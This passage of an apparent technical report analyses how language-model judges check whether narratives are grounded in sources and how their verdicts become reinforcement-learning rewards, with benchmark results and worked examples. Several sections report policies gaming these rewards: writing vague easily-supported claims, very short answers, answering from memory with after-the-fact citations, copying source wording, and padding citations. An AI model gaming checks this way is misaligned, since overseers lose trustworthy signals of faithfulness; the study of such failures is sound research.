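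Pavlíček and colleagues' results suggest that judging is much harder when the passages are on the right subject. They tested 65 claims that annotators had labelled as lacking enough information in Wikipedia. When the collection being searched had nothing on the claim's subject, the check got 1 of 39 wrong. When it had sentences about a closely related claim, the check got 15 of 26 wrong. Nearly all of these errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". A retriever is designed to find passages on the right subject, so testing a judge on invented claims with random passages will overstate its accuracy.

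What a judge learned in training can also cause errors. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), language models graded answers to questions by comparing them with a reference answer. When the researchers replaced the reference with one that contradicted what a judge had learned, the judge tended to follow its own knowledge instead. It graded almost as accurately as it had with the original reference when the replacement agreed with its knowledge.

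The port is invented, so no judge can remember it. If it were real and a famous novel had described its harbour master weeping, a judge might accept C5 because of the novel. Memory can also cause false rejections. If most books put the number of sick at forty but the harbour log records eleven, the judge may reject a narrative that follows the log. People often go to an archive to correct the usual account, so this error would affect some of the most valuable claims.

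Removing the supporting passage and asking again can show whether the judge is relying on its memory instead of the passages. It probably is if the verdict is still "supported" and no other passage supports the claim. Training a judge to keep to the evidence may help, but most fact-checking studies use language models without such training, according to *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026).

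### Can human labels be the standard?

Researchers usually measure a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so any mistake in the labels distorts the result. Many benchmarks give each summary only one label, and by their own definition a single unsupported sentence should make the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias*, published in August 2026, tested whether people apply that rule or accept a summary when most of it is right.

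Five openly available models judged each sentence separately, giving it 1 if it was faithful and 0 if it was not. The researchers calculated the minimum and the average for each summary. In a summary with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one, the minimum is 0 and the average is 0.67. If the models judge sentences accurately and people follow the strict rule, the human labels should correlate better with the minimum. Instead, the labels correlated better with the average for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two.

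The two clearest results are weaker than they look. One is from HaluEval, where the correlations for the largest model were 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the minimum. HaluEval treats the original summaries of news articles as faithful and the versions altered by ChatGPT as unfaithful. Nobody labelled the summaries, so the result can't show how people judge them. The other result is from a mixed set that the paper calls AggreFact-Other, which includes many texts that aren't summaries. An annotator found that 54% of the sentences in a sample of this set were fragments or otherwise unclear.

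Errors by the models could also explain part of the pattern, because one wrong rejection changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but only slightly lowers the average. The researchers calculated how many errors their test could tolerate and report that every model was safely below the limit. However, on AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, their confidence intervals extend above the limit for all five models.

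The manual review is more convincing. It covered summaries that had been labelled faithful although all five models rejected at least one sentence. An annotator compared the rejected sentences with the source and found that 61 of 78 were unfaithful. These summaries were selected because they looked wrong, so the review can't show how common bad labels are, but it does show that they exist on all four benchmarks.

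People can miss errors even when they label single sentences. The researchers split sentences that people had labelled faithful into smaller claims, and reviewed 20 in which all five models rejected at least one part. They confirmed errors in nine. One sentence stated that a resolution had passed unanimously, when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". Another presented a recommendation to a city as a decision. In the other 11 cases, the models may have been too strict, or the program may have split the sentence badly.

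Suppose a historian reads a port narrative containing C1, C2, C3 and C5, finds every claim except C5 in the archive, and labels the whole paragraph faithful. A check that correctly rejects C5 would then be marked wrong, so developers who compared checks using these labels would choose a more lenient one. Labeling each claim separately and having the historian record which passages support it would be safer. Developers could also use that record to tell whether the search missed a passage or the judge misread it.

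### Scores on current benchmarks

The main benchmark for judges is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets. Each example has a document, a claim and a human label, so it tests the judge without the search. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, which in this report's terms is

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=1-\frac{\text{false rejection rate}+\text{false acceptance rate}}{2}$$

*HalluGuard* (2025) reports that the open model Qwen3-32B scored 77.6% on average across the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Its scores ranged from 60.2% on ExpertQA, where specialists judged answers in their own fields, to 90.0% on REVEAL, which tests steps in a chain of reasoning. Historical narratives may well be closer to the ExpertQA answers, but the benchmark can't be used to check this because none of its datasets is devoted to historical writing.

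A score of 77.6% means the two error rates average 22.4%. The judge might reject 10% of supported claims and accept 34.8% of unsupported ones, or the other way round. *GauntletScore* (2026) also warns that two checks with the same balanced accuracy can make different errors. It cites a test on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims in which a small model and a leading one were statistically tied but made different errors.

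*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, to choose judges for a test of answers based on a supplied document. It compared models and prompts on 320 private examples, about four-fifths of which had the same label. Macro-F1 was used rather than accuracy because a judge that always gave that label would be right about 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

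Some of the newest scores come from Pavlíček and colleagues, who gave ten models the same packets for 293 claims from three datasets. The datasets are FEVER; FEVER 2.0, whose Wikipedia claims people wrote to be difficult for automatic checks; and AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. The last column counts the claims labelled "supported" or "refuted" that the model marked "not enough information".

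| Judge | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Marked as lacking evidence, out of 215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80.0% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 17 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 83.0% | 78.5% | 68.0% | 37 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 84.0% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0% | 79.6% | 60.0% | 50 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 80.0% | 62.4% | 64.0% | 44 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72.0% | 60.2% | 53.0% | 82 |
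| Phi-4 14B | 80.0% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 60 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 85.0% | 78.5% | 60.0% | 43 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81.0% | 72.0% | 54.0% | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.0% | 73.1% | 48.0% | 40 |

Larger models were not reliably better. The smallest Qwen model had the best score on AVeriTeC and the fewest claims in the last column, but the researchers had used these claims while developing a system around it, which may have helped. Two-thirds of the AVeriTeC claims are false, so answering "refuted" every time would score 66%, and only two judges did better. The researchers didn't check whether these packets contained enough evidence, so some verdicts of "not enough information" may have been reasonable.

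All ten are open models that are small by 2026 standards. The largest commercial models would probably do better but cost more. *GauntletScore* mentions one checker that scored about 2.9 points below a leading model at roughly 1/64 of the price.

### When the sources disagree

Suppose the port archive also has the letter in which the Amity's master insisted that his ship was healthy. A narrative claims that everyone aboard arrived in good health. An entailment model might give this claim a probability of 0.97 based on the letter. Taking the maximum ignores P1, so the claim passes even though the harbour log contradicts it. C1 also passes, because P1 supports it, so two narratives that contradict each other could both get full marks.

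Many entailment models also give the probability that a passage contradicts the claim. The program can keep the highest contradiction probability as well as the highest support probability, and mark the claim as disputed if both are high. A prompted judge needs instructions that let it answer that a passage contradicts the claim.

A judge that can label evidence as conflicting may still use that label badly. AVeriTeC includes such a label, and Pavlíček and colleagues' main system got none of the six claims with that label right. That is a tiny sample, but they also cite a shared competition on AVeriTeC in which no system scored above 0.1 on the label, which suggests that the difficulty is general. It helped somewhat to have the program reject a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" when the judge had marked some passages as supporting the claim and others as refuting it. The rules about conflicts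 changed five verdicts, all of which had been wrong.

The judge also can't detect a conflict if the packet contains only one side. A search for "arrived in good health" would probably rank the master's letter far above the harbour log. The program could also search for the opposite of each claim, such as sickness aboard the Amity. If it finds both sides, the narrative can attribute the disputed claim to the master.

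In some archives every source takes the same side, so no conflict appears. Ortu and colleagues' dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, shows how much the choice of sources matters in such cases. It covers 500 contested events of the 20th and 21st centuries in 45 countries. For each event, it includes a factual narrative based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist one based on distortions that governments or political movements have promoted.

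A grounding check that used only the revisionist narrative as its source would accept a paragraph that repeated the distortion and reject one that followed the scholarship. If it used only the factual narrative, the verdicts would reverse. Ortu and colleagues did not run this experiment, since their judges received both narratives and decided which one a text was closer to. But the result follows from the definition of support, and a real archive can be just as one-sided if a government decided what to keep.

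Language models will readily write either the factual or the revisionist version of an event. Five models wrote about each event in 11 formats, such as textbook passages and museum labels. The share of texts that failed to match the factual narrative ranged across models from 10.6% to 31.6% when the prompts asked for accurate information, and from 80.7% to 96.9% when they asked for the revisionist version.

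The results also depended on the choice of judge. Of the same texts by GPT-4.1-mini, 8.3% failed to match the factual narrative according to one judge and 28.2% according to another. The final verdicts were the majority vote of three judges, which agreed with the majority of five human raters 86.2% of the time. That comparison used only 30 texts, and no professional historians helped write the narratives or rate the texts.

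The texts that failed often omitted or softened the worst facts but rarely denied them outright, as when a text calls a state-organised famine "agricultural difficulties". If an official report in the archive uses the same phrase, a grounding check will find support for it.

### Was the passage missed or misread?

To find out where a check goes wrong, we need to know whether the evidence reached the judge. Pavlíček and colleagues measured this on 293 claims, 100 each from FEVER and AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0. In the Wikipedia datasets, annotators had marked one or more sets of sentences as sufficient to settle each claim, apart from those labelled as lacking evidence. For claim *i*, let 𝒜ᵢ be the collection of these sets, and let *Pᵢ* be the passages present at some stage, such as in the packet. Recovery is complete if

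$$\exists A\in\mathcal{A}_i:\ A\subseteq P_i$$

The packet must contain at least one of the marked sets in full. For C3 the only set is P3 and P4 together, so a packet with just P4 doesn't count. If the check rejects C3 with that packet, the search is the first thing to examine. If both entries were in the packet and C3 was still rejected, the fault lies with the judge or with a rule applied after the judge's verdict.

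The researchers ran the same claims twice with different *stores* (the collections to be searched). In the first run, the stores held only evidence that the annotators had marked. FEVER's store had 46 passages, FEVER 2.0's had 52, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten questions with answers. In the second run, the store was all of Wikipedia (20.8 million passages) for FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC. Both runs used Qwen 3.5 9B as the judge and a packet of at most eight passages. A single search combined word matching with embeddings and reranked the results.

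With the small stores, the packet had complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The check still got 62 of the 228 wrong.

| What happened to the evidence | Errors with small stores | Errors with full stores |
|---|---|---|
| It was missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| It was in the store, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but it didn't reach the packet | 2 | 3 |
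| The program failed to complete the check | 4 | 2 |
| It was complete in the packet, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The most common error with the small stores was marking a claim as lacking evidence when its label was "supported" or "refuted". This happened to 34 claims, and for 33 of them the packet had complete evidence. The judge itself gave no definite verdict on 15 of those 33. It gave a definite verdict on each of the other 18, but one of the program's rules overturned it.

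Without the saved records, the judge would have seemed overcautious in these 18 cases. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge had a passage showing that the holiday does honour them, and it correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted. But it entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage and changed the answer to "not enough information". The same thing happened with four other claims.

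Another rule was meant to check who had said what, but it triggered a second review whenever a claim contained a word from a list of reporting words, such as "said" or "declared". The claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" got a second review because the program treated "states" as a verb. This rule accounts for eight of the 18 overturned verdicts.

The rules look much better when the purpose is a grounding check. Such a check has to separate supported claims from all others, so it doesn't matter whether a refuted claim is labeled "refuted" or "not enough information". Of the 33 cases the study lists, 26 were refuted claims, which a grounding check should reject anyway. In the five cases like Labor Day, the rule prevented a false acceptance.

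The remaining seven were supported claims, so they would be false rejections. They include the three described earlier, where the judge marked two passages as partial or failed to divide two numbers. In another case, the judge did not connect "started living" with a date of birth, the same kind of failure as rejecting C2. Seven cases are too few to estimate how common each type is. The researchers also used another language model, Claude, to help classify the judge's reasons.

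When the researchers reran the small-store check with identical requests, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed, although the model's settings were supposed to make its output repeatable. A single verdict on C2 is therefore weak evidence about how the judge treats paraphrase, and differences of a few points between two methods may mean nothing.

With the full stores, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on FEVER, from 74.2% to 57.0% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65.0% to 36.0% on AVeriTeC. Complete evidence reached the packet for 109 of the 128 Wikipedia claims that had any, down from 127, but the check made 27 errors on those claims in both runs. Almost all of the loss on Wikipedia came from the 65 claims labelled as lacking evidence, where the number of correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14. When the passages were on the right subject, the judge nearly always labelled the claim supported or refuted. In a grounding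 check, each "supported" verdict on these 65 claims would be a false acceptance, unless the full Wikipedia contained evidence that the annotators had missed, which the researchers didn't check.

On AVeriTeC the search probably matters more, but the comparison is less controlled because the small stores held answers that annotators had written with the verdict in mind, whereas the full stores held ordinary web pages. For 60 of the 99 claims that cited web pages, at least one of those pages was missing from the full store. The packet contained all the cited pages for only six claims. But accuracy also halved on the 39 claims whose pages were all available, from 26 correct to 13.

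An archive search is more like the run with full stores, so a test on a few hand-picked passages will probably overstate how well a historical check works. The exact losses won't carry over. The claims concern encyclopedia entries and public affairs, there are only about 100 from each dataset, and the researchers had already used all of them while developing the system. They also tested only one small model as the judge in this comparison.

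More searching did not recover the lost accuracy. The researchers tried two programs. One had the model judge whether the packet was sufficient and searched again if it was not, and the other planned up to three questions in advance. With the full stores, they scored between 2 points below and 3 points above the single search. In a later run with fewer unexplained changes in the verdicts, the first program gained between 1 and 4 points. An agent that chose its own searches gained 4 points on FEVER and 6 on AVeriTeC but lost 5 on FEVER 2.0, and all three differences could be due to chance. Its packets had complete evidence for fewer claims than those of the single search. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than the single search, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher. It used almost nine model calls per claim, compared with about one for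 the single search.

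## How a faithfulness gate turns verdicts into reward

A grounding check gives a verdict on each claim, but reinforcement learning needs a single number as the reward for the whole text. The rule that combines the verdicts determines how much one wrong verdict changes the reward. If the check wrongly rejects C2, a narrative with 20 claims might lose a twentieth of its reward under one rule and all of it under another.

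### Comparing drafts of the same narrative

A common training method is group-relative training, also called GRPO. The policy writes several drafts for the same prompt, often eight, and a program gives each draft *i* a reward *rᵢ*. The training procedure then compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *μ* is the average reward in the group, *σ* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *Aᵢ* is called the advantage. Training makes drafts with a positive advantage more likely and drafts with a negative one less likely. Suppose two of eight port narratives get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two have an advantage of 1.73 and the six have −0.58. If all eight get 0, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The advantage applies to every word of a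 draft, so if C5 makes a draft fail, training also makes its accurate sentence about the Amity less likely. Most systems add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

### Four reward designs

Suppose a narrative has *n* claims, and *vᵢ* is 1 if the check marks claim *i* as supported and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest reward is the share of claims that pass:

$$R_{\text{share}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

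If the retriever finds nothing relevant to C2, C3 and C5, each of them costs the narrative 1/*n*. A policy could get full marks by writing one safe claim and stopping. The version of VeriScore that Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use to score answers guards against this. It is an *F*₁ score, like those in the FABLES results, with precision *P* and recall *R* defined as

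$$P=\frac{S}{n},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right)$$

*S* is the number of supported claims, and *K* is the number expected in a good answer. If *K* is 20, a narrative whose only claim is supported has a precision (*P*) of 1 but a recall (*R*) of 0.05, so it scores only about 0.10.

A hard gate pays the main reward only if every claim passes:

$$R_{\text{hard}}=q\prod_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

Here *q* is the main reward, such as a rating of how well the narrative answers the prompt. One failed claim makes the product zero, so if the search finds nothing for C2, the narrative loses the whole main reward, just as it would for C5.

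A graded gate blocks only text that is completely unfaithful. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LazyMem*, trained a small model to select messages from long conversations and shorten them, so that another model can answer questions from them. A judge compares each shortened message with the original and scores its faithfulness *f* and its usefulness *u* as 0, 1 or 2. The message then earns

$$Q=\mathbb{1}[f>0]\cdot\frac{f+u}{4}$$

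where the symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A partly faithful message can therefore earn 0.75 if it is very useful, the same as a fully faithful message that is only partly useful. Yu and colleagues chose graded scores because they let group-relative training distinguish between more drafts than a pass or fail would. Their ablation studies didn't test the gate separately, so its contribution is unknown.

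In LazyMem, the judge always has the right source message, so a failed search can't cause a false rejection. In an archive, C2, C3 and C5 would each score 0 if the search found nothing and the judge scored them one at a time. If the judge scored the whole narrative at once, one supported claim might make it "partly faithful". C5 would then reduce the reward by at most a quarter.

The last design punishes contradiction but not missing support. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, call theirs Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR:

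$$R_{\text{contra}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the judge finds no contradiction with the retrieved passages}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Their abstract describes this as a reward only for output that is entirely correct, which sounds like a hard gate. The formula and the judge's instructions are more lenient, because information absent from the passages still gets full marks if nothing contradicts it. C2, C3 and C5 therefore incur no penalty when the search fails. C5 also incurs none when the search works perfectly, because nothing in the port archive contradicts the harbour master's tears.

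The table compares two drafts under each design, one with C1, C2, C3 and C5, and one with only C1, C2 and C3. In this example, both drafts get full marks for quality and usefulness, and the graded gate scores each draft as a whole.

| Reward design | Search finds evidence only for C1: with C5 | Without C5 | Search finds all the evidence: with C5 | Without C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1 |
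| Hard gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Graded gate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Contradiction gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hard gate separates the two drafts best when the search works, but it doesn't separate them at all when the search fails. Only the share still gives the honest draft a higher reward after a failed search. The gap is small, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small gaps within a group, so it could still affect training. No design can separate C2 from C5 when P2 is missing from the packet, so each design either penalizes both claims or penalizes neither.

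### The share and the contradiction gate in practice

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the openly available models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on prompts from real chatbot conversations. They saved up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, BM25 picked eight passages from these pages, and a larger model compared the whole answer with those passages in one pass. Skipping the step that splits the text into claims made this check two to four times faster than using VeriScore as the reward.

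| Qwen3-8B | Incorrect claims in long answers | Quality of general chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Trained on the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Trained with the contradiction gate | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The evaluation counted a claim as incorrect if the retrieved evidence didn't support it. The contradiction gate therefore reduced unsupported claims even though it never penalized them directly, probably because the web has so much information about most of these subjects that an invented date of birth will conflict with some page. The gate would probably help less with a port archive, where far more invented details could go uncontradicted.

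Training with the contradiction gate also made the answers shorter. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. That is a good result, but the reward alone doesn't guarantee it, because an empty text contradicts nothing and would earn the full reward. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the policy began to write very short, uninformative answers.

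The share reward lowered chat quality, which Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute to the policy writing vague or irrelevant statements that are easy to support. They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. This reward is less sensitive to failed searches, because irrelevant passages contradict none of the drafts and every draft gets the same reward. But the policy again learned to add true statements that were less relevant to the question.

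The contradiction gate's advantage did not hold up in a separate comparison. Luo and colleagues trained several models with both rewards and scored them with the *F*₁ measure above, which penalizes answers with too few supported claims. Qwen3-8B started at 65.6 and ended at 65.2 with the share and 65.8 with the contradiction gate. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the share and 68.1 with the gate. On Qwen3-14B, the share did slightly better. The starting model seems to have mattered more than the choice of reward.

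### MedAgent-R1, a hard gate in medicine

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) used a hard gate to train a system that answers medical exam questions. The policy, based on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searches clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts. The program numbers the results. The policy then writes an evidence summary, in which each claim must cite at least one numbered result, before giving its answer.

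Before reinforcement learning, the policy learned to imitate about 38,000 examples made with larger models. The researchers had kept only examples with correct answers and well-supported evidence. The policy then practised on a separate pool of 12,000 questions, writing eight drafts for each question it received. The reward for a draft was

$$R=r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0]+0.2\,r_{\text{valid}}+0.5\,r_{\text{faith}}+0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

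- *r*<sub>acc</sub> is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- *r*<sub>valid</sub> is the share of searches that returned something relevant.
- *r*<sub>concise</sub> is a penalty for searching, which grows from 0 to −1 over eight searches.
- *r*<sub>faith</sub> measures whether the cited results support the claims.

For the last term, an entailment model scores each claim against the results it cites, and the program keeps each claim's highest score, as in the maximum rule described earlier. A claim without a citation scores 0. If every claim scores above 0.7, *r*<sub>faith</sub> is the average of the scores. Otherwise, *r*<sub>faith</sub> is −0.5, which closes the gate.

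Suppose a draft has the correct answer, three relevant searches, and claims that score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. Its reward is 1 + 0.2 + 0.44 − 0.04, or about 1.60. If the second claim scored 0.60 instead, the reward would fall to 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.04, or about −0.09. A draft with the wrong answer and three well-supported claims would get 0.60, much more than a draft with the correct answer and one poorly supported claim.

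The reward should include faithfulness because correct answers often come with bad reasoning. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected step-by-step answers to questions about supplied texts and had people label each step. A step counted as faithful if the texts supported it or if it followed logically from them, including by combining passages. Of the answers with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right conclusion. A reward for correct conclusions alone would treat those answers as perfect. The researchers had selected cases on which automatic judges disagreed, so the rate for ordinary answers may differ.

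Chen, Zhang and Cai found that such a reward makes the problem worse. They tested evidence summaries on 800 questions and counted a claim as fabricated if it had no citation or if none of its cited results supported it, so some "fabricated" claims may be true. "Evidence coverage" compares the summary with a list of claims that physicians thought it should contain, and accuracy is an average over four sets of exam questions.

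| Training | Fabricated claims | Evidence coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.5% | 65.1 | 69.6% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 31.8% | 58.7 | 74.6% |
| Full reward | 4.7% | 82.6 | 75.1% |
| Full reward without the gate | 12.8% | 74.2 | 75.0% |
| Full reward without the gate or *r*<sub>faith</sub> | 28.5% | 61.3 | 74.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers nearly doubled the rate of fabricated claims. The policy trained this way had apparently learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. When the researchers replaced its search results with results for unrelated questions, its accuracy fell by only 5 points. The policy trained with the full reward lost 17 points, so it relied much more on the evidence.

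The gate cut fabricated claims from 12.8% to 4.7%, but this ablation doesn't compare requiring every claim to pass with rewarding the share that pass. Even without the gate, *r*<sub>faith</sub> drops to −0.5 when a single claim fails. In the worked example, that would lower the reward from 1.60 to 0.91. All the versions with a faithfulness term therefore penalize one bad claim heavily, and the gate increases the penalty.

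The main result looks fairly solid within medicine. GPT-5.5, rather than the entailment model used in training, judged the claims, and a second judging model gave nearly the same rates. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 300 claims and found 29.9% fabricated after training on correct answers alone, compared with 5.2% after training with the full reward. The sample was weighted towards suspect claims, so the gap is more informative than either rate. A 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with rates of 30.5% and 4.3%. The full reward also raised a safety score for simulated patient consultations from 51.3 to 64.5.

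There was little sign of copying. Word overlap between the summaries and the evidence (0 for none, 1 for identical) rose from 0.31 after imitation to 0.34 after training with the full reward. However, medical guidelines are in modern English, which the policy would write anyway. If a judge has trouble with old wording, a policy that has to describe a port from minutes written in 1847 gains more from copying. Doubling the weight of the faithfulness reward *r*<sub>faith</sub> to 1.0 in MedAgent-R1 raised evidence coverage to 86.2, but the policy began to hedge and accuracy fell to 74.1%.

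Historical narratives also lack the answer key that exam questions have, so applying the method to them would require a replacement for *r*<sub>acc</sub>, perhaps a rating by another model. If that rating is unreliable, the reward will be unreliable even for narratives that pass the gate.

### What the judge in MedAgent-R1 reads

The entailment model reads only the results that the policy cited. In an outside check, a retriever has to find P2 from the wording of C2. In MedAgent-R1's design, a policy that had read P2 before writing C2 would cite it, so the passage would go straight to the entailment model and a mismatch in vocabulary could not cause a failed search. The entailment model could still misread P2.

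C3 would probably fail even if the policy cited both burial entries, because the program scores them separately and keeps the higher score, which was 0.05 in the earlier example. GPT-5.5's fabrication test has the same weakness, since it also checks whether at least one cited result is enough by itself. The low rate of 4.7% therefore can't show that the system handles combined claims well. The policy may have learned to avoid them, or to split them into parts that each need only one source.

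Relying on the policy's own citations also leaves a gap that an outside search would cover, because the policy chooses both what to search for and what to cite. It could cite the letter from the Amity's master for a claim that everyone aboard was well, and the judge would never see the harbour log. A program could use citations to establish support and an outside search to find contradictions.

A policy can also raise its chance of passing by citing many results for each claim, since every extra citation is another chance of a high score. Chen, Zhang and Cai added the penalty for searching to discourage this. Without it, fabricated claims rose only from 4.7% to 5.8%, so the tactic doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in their tests.

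The entailment model was 89.3% accurate on a set of medical examples. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.7 using 200 labelled pairs of claims and evidence. At that threshold, 87.5% of the claims the model flagged were unsupported. It caught 84.2% of the unsupported claims and falsely accepted the other 15.8%. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same pairs to choose the threshold. The paper also gives 87.5% and 84.2% for a different task, matching claims to the physicians' lists, so it is not entirely clear what these two percentages measure.

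The false rejection rate depends on how many of the 200 pairs were unsupported, and the paper doesn't report that number. The model falsely rejected about 12% of the supported claims if half the pairs were unsupported, or about 4% if a quarter were.

Physicians accepted 82% of claims that needed a small inference, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. In one example, the result stated that a drug was not recommended below a certain level of kidney function, and the claim was that a patient well above that level needed no change of dose. GPT-5.5 was used only for evaluation, but an equally strict judge used to set the reward would withhold it for many inferences that an expert would allow.

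### An all-claims rule on long narratives

The sample evidence summaries in *MedAgent-R1* contain three claims each. A historical narrative of a few paragraphs could easily contain 20, and an all-claims rule becomes much harsher as the number grows. If the check falsely rejects each supported claim with probability *f*, independently of the others, a completely faithful narrative with *n* claims passes with probability

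$$P(\text{pass})=(1-f)^n$$

| Number of claims | *f* = 0.02 | *f* = 0.05 | *f* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

A check that correctly accepts 90% of supported claims would fail 88% of faithful narratives with 20 claims. For half of them to pass, *f*, the share of supported claims wrongly rejected, would have to be about 3.4%. The two estimates of *f* for MedAgent-R1's entailment model are 4%, at which 44% of these narratives would pass, and 12%, at which 8% would pass.

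In group-relative training, low pass rates also waste prompts. With 20 claims and *f* at 0.10, all eight drafts in a group would fail 35% of the time even if every one were faithful. With 40 claims, they would all fail 89% of the time. The gated part of the reward would be the same for the whole group and provide no training signal. The real figures could be higher, because drafts of the same narrative tend to contain the same claims, and a claim that the check rejects in one draft is likely to fail in the others.

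False acceptances weaken the gate further. If the check accepts an unsupported claim with probability *a*, a narrative with one invented claim among 20 passes with probability (1 − *f*)¹⁹ × *a*. Metropolitansky and Larson's retrieval-based check on news answers rejected about 10% of supported claims (*f* ≈ 0.10) and accepted about 43% of unsupported ones (*a* ≈ 0.43). At those rates, a faithful narrative of 20 claims passes 12.2% of the time, and one with an invented claim passes 5.8% of the time. Removing the invented claim roughly doubles the chance of a reward, but cutting a faithful narrative from 20 claims to 10 almost triples it, from 12.2% to 34.9%. Unless the main reward increases with detail, the policy gains more from shortening its narratives than from removing the invented claim.

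A share reward doesn't have this problem with length, since a faithful narrative gets 0.90 on average however long it is. But one invented claim among 20 lowers the average only to 0.88, while false rejections alone make the scores of faithful drafts vary with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A draft with an invention will therefore often score higher than a faithful one.

These calculations assume that every supported claim is equally likely to fail, but error rates differ by type of claim. Suppose half of the narratives stay so close to the wording of their sources that the check never rejects a claim, and the other half paraphrase and have 20% of their supported claims rejected. The average *f* is still 0.10. If each narrative has 20 claims, all of the close copies would pass, along with about 1% of the paraphrased narratives.

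## How errors of the check change what the model learns to write

In that last example, every close copy passed and almost every paraphrased narrative failed, although all of them were faithful. A policy trained on those verdicts would learn to copy. Errors mostly just slow training down unless they depend on something the policy can change in its writing, such as how closely it follows the source's wording.

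### Random errors

Suppose the check wrongly rejects any faithful text with probability *f* and wrongly accepts any unfaithful text with probability *a*, whatever the text is about and however it is worded. Let *F* be 1 for a faithful text and 0 for an unfaithful one, and let the reward *R* be 1 if the text passes. A faithful text then earns 1 − *f* on average and an unfaithful one earns *a*, which a single formula can express:

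$$E[R\mid F]=a+(1-a-f)\,F$$

Group-relative training subtracts the group's average reward. If a share *m* of the drafts is faithful, that average is expected to be *a* + (1 − *a* − *f*)*m*, and subtracting it leaves

$$E[R\mid F]-E[\text{group average}]=(1-a-f)\,(F-m)$$

With a perfect check, the right side would be *F* − *m*. Random errors therefore multiply every expected difference by

$$J=1-a-f$$

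As long as *J* is positive, faithful drafts earn more reward than unfaithful ones, though the gap is smaller than with a perfect check. At zero, both earn the same and the policy drifts. Below zero, training favours unfaithful text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checks in reinforcement learning, uses *J* to explain many of the results. *J* equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the judge that scored 77.6% on LLM-AggreFact has a *J* of about 0.55.

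An all-claims gate makes the gap much smaller. If *f* and *a* are the error rates for single claims, replacing one of *n* supported claims with an invented one lowers the chance of passing by

$$(1-f)^n-(1-f)^{n-1}a=(1-f)^{n-1}(1-a-f)$$

For the check on news answers (*f* ≈ 0.10, *a* ≈ 0.43), the factor for a single claim is 0.47, but the gap in average reward between two narratives of 20 claims is only 0.06. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation restores part of the gap, because rewards vary less when nearly every narrative fails. In a large group split evenly between the two narratives, the gap after division is about 0.22, compared with 2 for a perfect check.

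Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and flipped the reward for 40% of the questions, which makes *J* 0.2. The model's score still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, close to the 75.85% it reached without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards flipped, whereas the formula predicts slower learning. The type of error also matters more than the formula predicts. In a coding experiment with *J* at 0.3, the policy's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

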